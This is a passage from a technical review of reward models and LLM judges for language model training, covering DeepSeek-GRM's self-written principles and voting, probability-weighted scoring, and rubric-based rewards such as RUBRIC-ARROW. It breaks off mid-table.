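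This result may partly reflect chance, because the listed PPO settings include only one random seed and reinforcement learning runs can differ a good deal from seed to seed. Xue also doesn't mention putting the reward models' scores on a common scale. If PIRA's scores varied less from answer to answer, the same KL coefficient would have kept its policy closer to the starting model, which would explain part of the stability. Plotting the gold reward against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, would separate the effect of a better reward model from the effect of a policy that changed less.

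The gold model is not a strong standard either. In Xue's main comparison, reward models of the same size and family agreed with AlpacaFarm's preferences on only 56.9% to 62.6% of pairs, depending on the method.

In a second check, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared answers from the PIRA-trained policy with answers from the starting policy, the policy trained on the plain reward model and the policy trained on Thomas with instructions. Each comparison ran three times with randomised prompts, and the majority result counted. GPT-4o preferred the PIRA policy to all three others. Neither this check nor the PPO test included a policy trained on WARM with instructions, the method that came closest to PIRA in accuracy.

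### Long answers and the cost of more instructions

PIRA helps less when answers are long. Xue trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. PIRA beat the plain model on HH-cleaned and on Oasst, a collection of conversations with volunteers, but did worse on UltraFeedback, whose answers are longer and more complex. Tests on subsets with controlled length showed that length caused most of the drop. Even when models were trained and tested on the same dataset, Thomas with instructions outscored PIRA on UltraFeedback for three of the four base models. One plausible reason is that the value head works from the representation at the end of the text, and after a long answer the instruction is many hundreds of words back.

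Averaging over instructions takes far more computation than averaging over dropout passes. Twelve dropout passes through the value head added about 7% to the time per score. Six instructions multiply the computation by six, because the model has to process the question and answer again after each instruction. GRPO with 64 answers per prompt would then need 384 runs of the reward model per prompt instead of 64. These can run in parallel, so the delay may grow less than sixfold. Training the reward model takes little extra computation, since each comparison includes only one instruction.

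Much of the sixfold increase in computation comes from putting the instruction first. In models of this kind, the representation of each word depends only on the text before it, so with the instruction at the end, where SALMON puts its principles, the model could process the question and answer once, store the result and add each instruction in turn. The instruction would also be close to the point where the value head computes the score, which might help with long answers. However, the model would process the answer without any information about the criteria. Xue tested only the order with the instruction first, in which going from one instruction to six raised accuracy on HH-cleaned by 1.2 points.

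## Judges that write their own principles, and voting over their judgements

PIRA's variety comes from ten instructions that Xue fixed in advance and that don't change with the question. A judge that writes its own criteria doesn't need such a list to vary, because each run can produce different criteria and a different score. DeepSeek-GRM, which came out in April 2025, is a judge of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it and uses the word "principle" for a criterion that the judge writes for a particular question.

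### From a question to a score

The judge is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Its prompt contains a question, all the answers to it, four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and an instruction to score strictly. The judge first writes principles for that question, each with a percentage weight, and critiques each answer against them. It then gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

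In one example, a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience that used analogies and metaphors. The judge weighted the depth of the analogies at 30%, coverage of the core material at 30%, clarity at 20% and how engaging the answer was at 20%. It found both answers clear and thorough but the second one's analogies more creative, and scored them 8 and 9. The benchmark's label also favoured the second answer, but a scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model scored the first higher. The judge writes the overall score directly, without a program to add up the weighted criteria, so the weights guide the score only loosely.

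Liu and colleagues call this scoring pointwise, but the judge reads the answers together, so a score can depend on which other answers are present. When the judge had to pick the best answer from a short list, seeing the whole list at once (62.3% correct on helpfulness) or one pair at a time (62.1%) made little difference. Those lists had at most six answers, far fewer than the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used in a GRPO group.

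### What a good principle is worth

Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. They had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times for each test item, then kept the principles that had led to the right choice. They compared these filtered principles with ones that each model wrote for itself, using Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky conversations from RewardBench, and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions.

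| Model and principles | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and less than two points from the filtered ones, even though the filter used the correct answers to what appear to be the same test items. A judge in actual use wouldn't have those answers. Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own principles, so the conclusion that self-written principles barely help doesn't hold for both models. For Gemma, the filtered principles had the further advantage of coming from a stronger model.

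### Training the judge to write useful principles

Liu and colleagues' training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, trains the judge to imitate the format. An existing DeepSeek model wrote three judgements for each question in a set of preference data. Liu and colleagues discarded every judgement that picked the wrong answer. They also dropped questions where all three judgements were right, because the judge would learn nothing from questions that easy.

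On some hard questions the model never picked the right answer. Hinted sampling can produce training examples for these questions by putting the right answer in the prompt and asking for a judgement that reaches it. However, the model sometimes skipped the analysis and simply gave the supplied answer, especially on reasoning problems. The unhinted examples were more useful. Leaving them out lowered the fine-tuned judge's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 68.8% to 67.4%, while leaving out the hinted ones lowered it to 68.0%.

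The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, and here the model in training is the judge itself. For each question, the judge writes four complete judgements. If $j^*$ is the answer that the preference data marks as best and $S_i$ is the score for answer $i$, each judgement earns

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_{j^*} > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

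A tie for first place therefore counts as a failure. For a question with a single answer, the judge gives a score of 0 or 1 and earns +1 if the score matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose three of the four judgements are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the advantages are 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. If all four were correct, the judge would learn nothing, and Liu and colleagues made such groups rarer by removing questions that a small model always got right. They also needed a fairly strong KL penalty, because with a weaker one the judge tended to collapse on some categories of question, such as ordinary chat.

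This reward checks only the final choice, not the principles, so the judge could in theory learn to write principles it doesn't use and decide on other grounds. Two results suggest that the principles help. A version of the judge without principles averaged 67.5%, against 69.9% with them. And when Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM's principles to GPT-4o, its accuracy on Chat Hard rose to 78.1%, slightly above the 77.8% it reached with the filtered set. The second result is less clear, because DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles. A principle that happens to describe the better answer's strengths would point any model that received it towards that answer.

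### Summing several judgements

To vote, the judge produces $k$ separate judgements of the same answers, and a program adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The program shuffles the answers before each judgement, so any preference for the first answer tends to cancel out. The judge writes new principles in each run, so the sum covers different criteria as well as different interpretations of the same ones.

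One of Liu and colleagues' examples asks for a short program to produce a number sequence. Answer A adds an extra term in one step and gives wrong results, and answer B is correct. DeepSeek-GRM judged the pair three times:

| Judgement | A (wrong) | B (correct) | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgement attributed a mistake to both programs and scored them equally. The other two identified the difference between the programs, so B's total score is much higher.

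Summing also gives finer scores. One judgement can give an answer only ten different scores, so two good answers often tie, but the sum of 32 judgements can take 289 values. If the judge would give two answers 8.3 and 8.1 on average, a single judgement will often score both 8, while the sum over many judgements will usually separate them. A pairwise judge can only vote for one answer or the other, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

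The last column of the table comes from a second model, the meta reward model, which is a scalar model also built on Gemma 2. It reads the question, the answers and one finished judgement, and Liu and colleagues trained it to predict whether the judgement picks the right answer. At scoring time, it rates all $k$ judgements, and the program adds up the scores from only the higher-rated half. Of these three judgements, the program would discard the first one first.

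The meta reward model may do more than detect careless critiques. Its input includes the answers, so it can also estimate which one is better and favour judgements that agree. The results for 32 judgements are consistent with this. The PPE benchmark is split into two parts here, one with pairs that people voted on and one in which a program or answer key determines which answer is right. RMB is a broad benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

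| Judgements kept out of 32 | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable tasks | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no meta reward model) | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Best 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Best 8 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Best 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary scalar model, for comparison | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

As the meta reward model's influence grows, the system takes on more of the scalar model's strengths and weaknesses, with accuracy rising on checkable tasks and falling on RMB. Keeping half the judgements probably works best because it combines two kinds of reward model that make different mistakes.

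### What voting gained

Liu and colleagues measured voting against a single judgement sampled at random. They also report greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its likeliest next token, so that repeated runs give the same text. These are average accuracies over the same four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Judge | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge, majority vote | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
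| Critique followed by a value head | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta reward model | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Going from one sample to 32 raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by 3.1 points. But a developer running only one judgement would use greedy decoding, which scores 69.9%. Plain voting beats greedy decoding by 0.7 points with eight times the computation and by 1.1 points with 32 times. For the pairwise judge, voting did worse than greedy decoding. The meta reward model improves accuracy more than the extra votes do, and raises the gain over greedy decoding to 2.9 points.

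The critique-plus-scalar model, which follows the method of *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gained only 0.3 points from eight samples. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its value head, which gave nearly the same score even when the critiques differed widely. Averaging can only remove scoring noise, and this model has little of it. Low noise is not a defect in itself, since the model's single-sample accuracy was higher than DeepSeek-GRM's.

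Voting also helped slightly less when the judge wrote no principles. Accuracy rose from 67.5% with greedy decoding to 68.0% with eight votes, a gain of 0.5 points compared with 0.7 with principles. Liu and colleagues explain that each set of principles is a different perspective on the question, so a judge without them has fewer perspectives to combine. This is reasonable, but a difference of 0.2 points is too small to support it. Writing principles affected accuracy much more than it affected the gain from voting.

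Liu and colleagues also compare voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, about the same as one greedy judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.4%). However, the larger model had far less fine-tuning data and no reinforcement learning, which biases the comparison in favour of voting.

### Where more votes didn't help

On PPE's checkable tasks, the ordinary scalar model was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, or 60.4% with 32 votes. The gap was widest for programming problems, where the scalar model picked the working program 68.8% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM picked it 50.1% of the time, which is about chance, and 49.9% with 32 votes.

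When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct answer to each problem, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on these tasks rose to 91.6%. It could compare an answer with a known solution but often couldn't work out the solution itself. They suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the text that correlate with correctness, whereas a judge that writes its reasoning has to carry out the check. If so, better reasoning should close the gap. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, though it did worse on several other categories. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since then, so the lead scalar models had on these tasks in 2025 is weak evidence about how they would compare with a judge built on a current model.

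A review of ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark found that the principles were usually sound but the judge failed to apply them. In one case, a user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer were out of date. One reply said it had no live data and explained where to find some. The other listed new "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM gave the most weight to its principle of price accuracy and credited the second reply with meeting it, though it had no way to check the prices. It still scored the first reply higher, 7 to 5. The benchmark's label favours the second reply, so this counts as an error, though many people would agree with the judge if the second reply's prices were made up.

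### How many judgements are worth taking

The arithmetic of majority voting explains why returns fall off so quickly. If a judge picks the right answer to a question with probability $p$ each time, independently, a majority of $k$ votes (for odd $k$) is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{k-j}$$

| One vote right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 11 right |
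|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

Voting makes the judge more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. On questions where that answer is wrong, more votes make the judge wrong more often, which offsets part of the gains on other questions. The formula may also explain why greedy decoding did so well, since the most likely judgement will often agree with the majority.

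*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often a judge disagrees with itself, but not whether its verdicts are correct. Two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and it took 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. But about a third of the questions got the same verdict every time, and more than a quarter had over 20% of verdicts in the minority. A fixed number of votes is therefore more than most questions need and too few for the rest.

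Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured accuracy instead. They work at Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. They had GPT-5.4 score each answer from 1 to 10, without extended reasoning, on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which the judge has to find the best of four answers. With one score per answer, accuracy was 71.7%. Adding a sentence about what to look for raised this to 74.7%, averaging eight scores raised it to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first three scores.

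That is a much larger gain than DeepSeek-GRM's, and the treatment of ties probably explains most of the difference. Liu and colleagues broke ties at random, but Lail and Markham counted every tie as a mistake. With one score per answer, 20.4% of their questions ended in a tie, and with eight scores only 4.5% did. In the extreme case, if every tie was between the right answer and one other, random tie-breaking would have given 81.9% for a single score and 83.8% for the average of eight, a gain of about two points.

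Lail and Markham chose the added sentence to suit the benchmark category of each question. For mathematics, where it helped most (by 12 points), they told the judge to check the logic, the steps and the final answer. A reward model in training would also have to identify each question's category first.

Since some questions need more votes than others, Lail and Markham tried several ways of taking a few judgements and asking for more only when the first few disagreed. They recommend none of them. The variance of a smaller model's scores was only a weak sign that the model was wrong. Given one question that it got right and one that it got wrong, the variance was higher for the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

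The gains from voting level off similarly quickly in other applications. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), taking the majority of three judgements raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and using five or seven did no better overall. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found diminishing returns, with larger gains on coding tasks than on research reports.

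Collecting more verdicts doesn't always bring a judge into agreement with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts a judge needs before it agrees with human voters about which of two AI systems is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 verdicts for 22 of 23 pairs of systems. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't reach the human result on eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna didn't on 16. Using a stronger model evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge will agree with people.

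### Reading the probabilities instead of counting votes

When a model is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Instead of sampling many scores and averaging them, one can read these probabilities $p(s)$ and compute the expected score directly:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s\,p(s)$$

Suppose the model gives answer A an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected scores are 8.4 and 7.6. If the judge writes nothing before the score, a single run is enough to compute the expected score, which is the value that the average of repeated samples would approach. A sampled yes-or-no verdict loses even more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes it as a one-bit reduction of the underlying probability, and so compares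 its own method with the probability.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score for four judge models. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, when judges scored answers one at a time without written reasoning, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

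Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and Wang and colleagues gave half credit for each tie. The expected score picked the right answer in 72% of those pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that scoring from the whole distribution usually beats taking one decoded score.

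Written reasoning weakens the method. If $c$ is the critique that the judge writes before its score $s$, the variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid c]\big)$$

Reading the probabilities after one critique removes the variation in scores that remains once the critique is fixed, but only further critiques can average out the variation between critiques. Wang and colleagues found that the first kind of variation shrinks when the judge reasons in writing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039, because the written reasoning had usually settled the verdict before the model gave a score. A judge like DeepSeek-GRM, whose runs differ mainly in their principles and critiques, therefore still needs voting. When Liu and colleagues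 weighted the pairwise judge's votes by token probability, its accuracy with eight samples rose from 67.6% to 68.1%.

Wang and colleagues tested judges that score answers separately or in pairs. When they used the expected score, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. The models were from 2024 or earlier and wrote only a brief explanation, so this may not hold for models that reason at length.

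### General criteria and criteria for the question

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the RMB benchmark used above, also tested how the wording of the criteria affects a judge. The benchmark covers 49 kinds of request and contains more than 18,000 pairs of answers. In the standard prompt, the judge chooses the more helpful answer. A longer version also listed relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. With the longer prompt, five of the six judges became less accurate at picking the best answer from a list, while the sixth gained 0.3 points. Mistral Large, for example, fell from 67.8% to 62.9%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the longer list of criteria makes the task harder, or that no single standard of helpfulness fits every request.

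Criteria written for each question did better. To label the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 list up to five key features of a good answer to each question, then score each answer by how many it had. On pairs where three human annotators agreed, these scores matched the humans' choice 84.7% of the time for helpfulness and 97.6% for harmlessness, compared with 76.0% and 85.6% when GPT-4 scored without the features. In another part of the project, the annotators also worked from such features. If they did so here too, some of the agreement comes from the annotators and GPT-4 sharing instructions.

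RMB used majority voting for a different purpose than Liu and colleagues did. Two large models compared each pair ten times, and Zhou and colleagues used the share of votes for the majority as a measure of confidence in the pair's label. They then gave high-confidence pairs more weight in the benchmark. People agreed more about those pairs, but the reweighted results were no better at predicting how well a reward model selects answers in practice. This is evidence against voting as a way to clean a benchmark, but it leaves open whether voting makes a judge more accurate.

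### Scalar and generative models on current benchmarks

Generative models performed well on RMB. GPT-4o led with 73.8%, and the best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because GPT-4 produced the labels. Scalar models tended to perform unevenly across benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.1% on the original RewardBench, the highest in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but only 60.2% on RMB.

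More recent results favour the best scalar models. *Skill-RM* (2026) collects scores on RewardBench 2 and two other tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1 (32 billion parameters) | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
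| RRM-32B | Generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B | Generative | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters leads on two of the three tests, ahead of generative models about four times its size. The other scalar model, with 70 billion, does much worse, so the type of model doesn't decide the ranking. A general-purpose model can match the leader when it is given a one-sentence criterion and eight of its scores are averaged. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% on RewardBench 2 this way in Lail and Markham's tests. They left out the benchmark's Ties subset, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also excludes because it has a different format, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The leading scalar model needs one short run per answer and generates no text.

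Finished models differ in their training data, which makes it hard to tell how much the format contributes. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building all their models on Gemma 2 with preference data from the same sources. Their scalar model averaged 68.6%, and DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% with greedy decoding. *RRC* (2026) reports a larger advantage for generative models in ranking answers when both types learn from the same preferences. The advantage nearly disappears when the generative model's probabilities serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this to a mismatch in training, where generative models learn to compare answers but the policy update needs a score for each one.

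## Scoring answers criterion by criterion with a rubric

DeepSeek-GRM weights its principles but isn't bound by the weights when it picks a score. A rubric judge has less freedom. A language model or a person lists the criteria for a good answer to the question, and the judge decides for each one whether the answer meets it. A program then computes a weighted average of these verdicts:

$$s = \frac{w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_K a_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

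Here $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. In the rubric for the note to the neighbour, the three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The short, direct answer A meets all three and scores 1. The warm but vague answer B meets only the friendliness criterion, which has weight 1, so it scores 1/6, or about 0.17.

### Rubrics as a training reward

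Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because a program can check the result. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a comparable reward for open questions in medicine and science. They had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, based on a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and three for showing the arithmetic, and subtracts one for ignoring the danger of correcting the acidosis too fast.

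They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program applied the formula above. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score gave the best results overall, so a fixed weighted sum is not necessarily the best way to use a rubric. The weights mattered little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the policy's score from 37.2% to 38.8% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

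Another experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge received in training | Policy's HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer | 23.9 |
| The same, plus a reference answer | 31.7 |
| The same, plus a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| The same, plus a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
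| The same, plus a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric written from the reference answer helped more than either. However, GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing, and the test uses rubrics, which favours policies that learned from rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over plain 1-to-10 scoring was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

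Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model score each answer from 0 to 100 on each criterion in a rubric 25 times, and took the mean. Where a program could check a criterion, such as the presence of a keyword, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They used the weighted totals to pick the better of two answers to each prompt, then trained a policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training.

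Their baseline used the same judge without a checklist and also averaged 25 scores. On FollowBench, which measures how often an answer meets every constraint in a request, the starting policy scored 71.4%. Training on the judge's overall scores lowered this to 70.3%, while training on the checklist scores raised it to 75.3%, or 73.8% without the program checks. Averaging had removed much of the noise from both rewards, so most of the difference must come from the criteria. Using five samples per criterion instead of 25 cut grading time from 92 hours to 40 and lowered scores only slightly on two other benchmarks, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for ambiguous constraints.

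A rubric also does some averaging of its own. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) considers verdicts with independent errors of variance $\tau^2$. If criterion $k$ has a share $\alpha_k$ of the total weight, the variance of the score is

$$\tau^2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^2$$

With $K$ equal weights, this variance is $\tau^2/K$. The neighbour rubric has shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so its variance is $0.39\,\tau^2$, about what 2.6 equally weighted criteria would give. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and a judge that misreads an answer will probably get several criteria wrong at once. Some criteria are also noisier than others, so *RAR^2* (2026) measures each criterion's reliability by separating the stable differences between answers on that criterion from the judge's noise.

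### Why yes-or-no verdicts produce ties

Suppose a third answer to the neighbour request, C, reads: "Maria, please keep Biscuit quiet after 10 pm. Thanks in advance." A judge could reasonably say yes to all three criteria, so C ties with A at 1, even though A is friendlier. If every answer in a GRPO group passes every criterion, the rewards are all equal and the model can't learn from them.

To break such ties, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the judge's confidence. In the weighted average, they replace $a_k$ with the margin between the probabilities that the judge gives to "true" and "false" as its verdict on criterion $k$:

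$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}$$

The margin runs from −1, for a certain no, to 1, for a certain yes. For the two notes, the figures might be:

| Criterion | Weight | A: probability of "true" | A: margin | C: probability of "true" | C: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for quiet after 10 pm | 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Has two sentences | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
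| Is friendly | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.97 | | 0.79 |

A now wins, mostly because the judge was unsure whether C is friendly. If the two probabilities add up to one, the margin ranks answers in the same order as the probability of "true". *SERPO* (2026) uses that probability for the same reason.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers from two benchmarks. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge got 312 of 488 InfoBench pairs right and 36 wrong, and tied on 140. The margins favored the right answer in 98 of the ties, and the number of correct choices rose to 408, or 84%. On IFBench, the judge got 255 pairs right and 74 wrong with yes-or-no verdicts, and tied on 115. Using the margins raised the number of correct choices to 315, or 71%.

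Jiang and colleagues compared the margins with random probabilities, which also reversed many of the judge's correct choices. A fairer comparison would keep the yes-or-no verdicts and break only the ties at random. That would give about 78% on InfoBench and 70% on IFBench, so the margins gained about five points on one benchmark and less than one point on the other. Without the margins, though, the policy would have nothing to learn from a tie.

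*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judgements have probabilities close to 0 or 1. Confidence scores then become almost the same as yes-or-no verdicts, and answers that would tie under those verdicts get nearly equal scores. Jiang and colleagues' judge may be prone to this because it writes an explanation before each verdict, which usually pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

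Answers can also tie by meeting different criteria. A curt one-sentence demand for quiet after 10 pm earns 3 of the 6 points, and so does a friendly two-sentence note that never mentions the noise. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the criteria like exam questions and estimates how well each one separates good answers from weak ones, so answers with equal points can still get different rewards. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers by hard rules first, then breaks ties by their average 0-to-100 scores on softer principles.

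### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

Most rubric systems rely on a large commercial model to write the rubric, judge the answers, or both. Rubric-ARROW (Jiang et al., May 2026) trains two 8-billion-parameter models for these jobs. The rubric-writing model sorts criteria into hard rules, which come from explicit requirements in the request and have a weight of 3, and principles such as clarity, which have a weight of 1. Its prompt rules out criteria that mention facts from the topic, so these rubrics, unlike the one for the acidosis question, don't supply the right answer. The judge has to determine it without the rubric's help.

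Both models first learn from existing rubrics and from verdicts by GPT-5-mini. They then train only on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. These pairs include no scores for individual answers or verdicts on criteria, so Jiang and colleagues had to derive each model's reward from the preference alone.

The judge is trained with the rubric writer frozen. It scores each answer six times under the same rubric. A judgement of the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a judgement of the rejected answer earns 1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average. All other judgements earn 0. Suppose three of the preferred answer's scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the rejected answer averages 0.5. The first two judgements earn 1 and the third earns 0, so GRPO makes judgements like the third less likely.

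They then freeze the judge and train the rubric writer, which writes six rubrics for each request. The judge scores both answers under each rubric. A rubric earns 1 if the preferred answer wins and −1 if it doesn't. To discourage repetitive lists, the shortest successful rubric earns 1.1 when the successful ones average at least five criteria. Without this bonus, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.3%. The whole cycle runs three times.

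Jiang and colleagues also work out how much the averaging helps the judge's training. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between the judge's average scores for the two answers, and let each single score vary around its average with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation is normal and independent, the probability that a judgement falls on the right side of the other answer's average over $n$ judgements is

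$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 1 under the root is the noise of the single judgement, and the $1/n$ is the noise left in the average. If both answers' scores were averages over $n$, the root would be $\sqrt{2/n}$ instead. When the gap equals the noise, $\Delta = \sigma$, the results are:

| Comparison | Probability of the right order |
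|---|---|
| One judgement against one | 0.76 |
| One judgement against an average of five | 0.82 |
| One judgement against a perfect average | 0.84 |
| An average of five against an average of five | 0.94 |

Averaging only one side can't raise the probability above 0.84, however many judgements go into the average. It still suits training, because GRPO needs a separate reward for each judgement. If both sides were averages, all the judgements of a pair would share one reward, and GRPO couldn't reinforce good judgements over bad ones. After training, users of the judge can average both sides. All these figures assume that $\Delta$ is positive, meaning that the judge's long-run average favours the right answer.

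### How accurate the trained judge is

Jiang and colleagues tested the judge on ten preference datasets. They also ran it five times per question and took the majority verdict, a method they call voting@5. Rubric-RM and RIFL are earlier rubric systems.

| Judge | One run (%) | Five votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| RIFL | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW, before reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 72.0 |
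| Rubric-ARROW, without the bonus for short rubrics | 72.3 | 74.3 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 73.1 | 75.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points and voting another 2.5. With one run, Rubric-ARROW scored close to the best version of RM-R1, a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters that averaged 74.0%, and with five votes it scored higher. In these tests, the rubric writer always output its most likely next word, so the five runs probably shared one rubric. If so, voting averaged out noise in the verdicts but not the effect of a poor rubric.

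Voting lowered accuracy on some tests. RIFL fell from 64.8% to 64.3% on the chat part of RM-Bench and from 42.3% to 41.9% on Precise IF, the part of RewardBench 2 that tests exact instructions. The version of Rubric-ARROW without the bonus for short rubrics fell from 43.9% to 38.1% on Precise IF. Voting tends to do harm when a judge is wrong more often than right, as these judges are on Precise IF, but the full Rubric-ARROW still rose from 42.9% to 45.0% there.

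A rubric can also make an untrained judge much worse. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 mini to write rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to apply them:

| Prompted judge | Average accuracy (%) |
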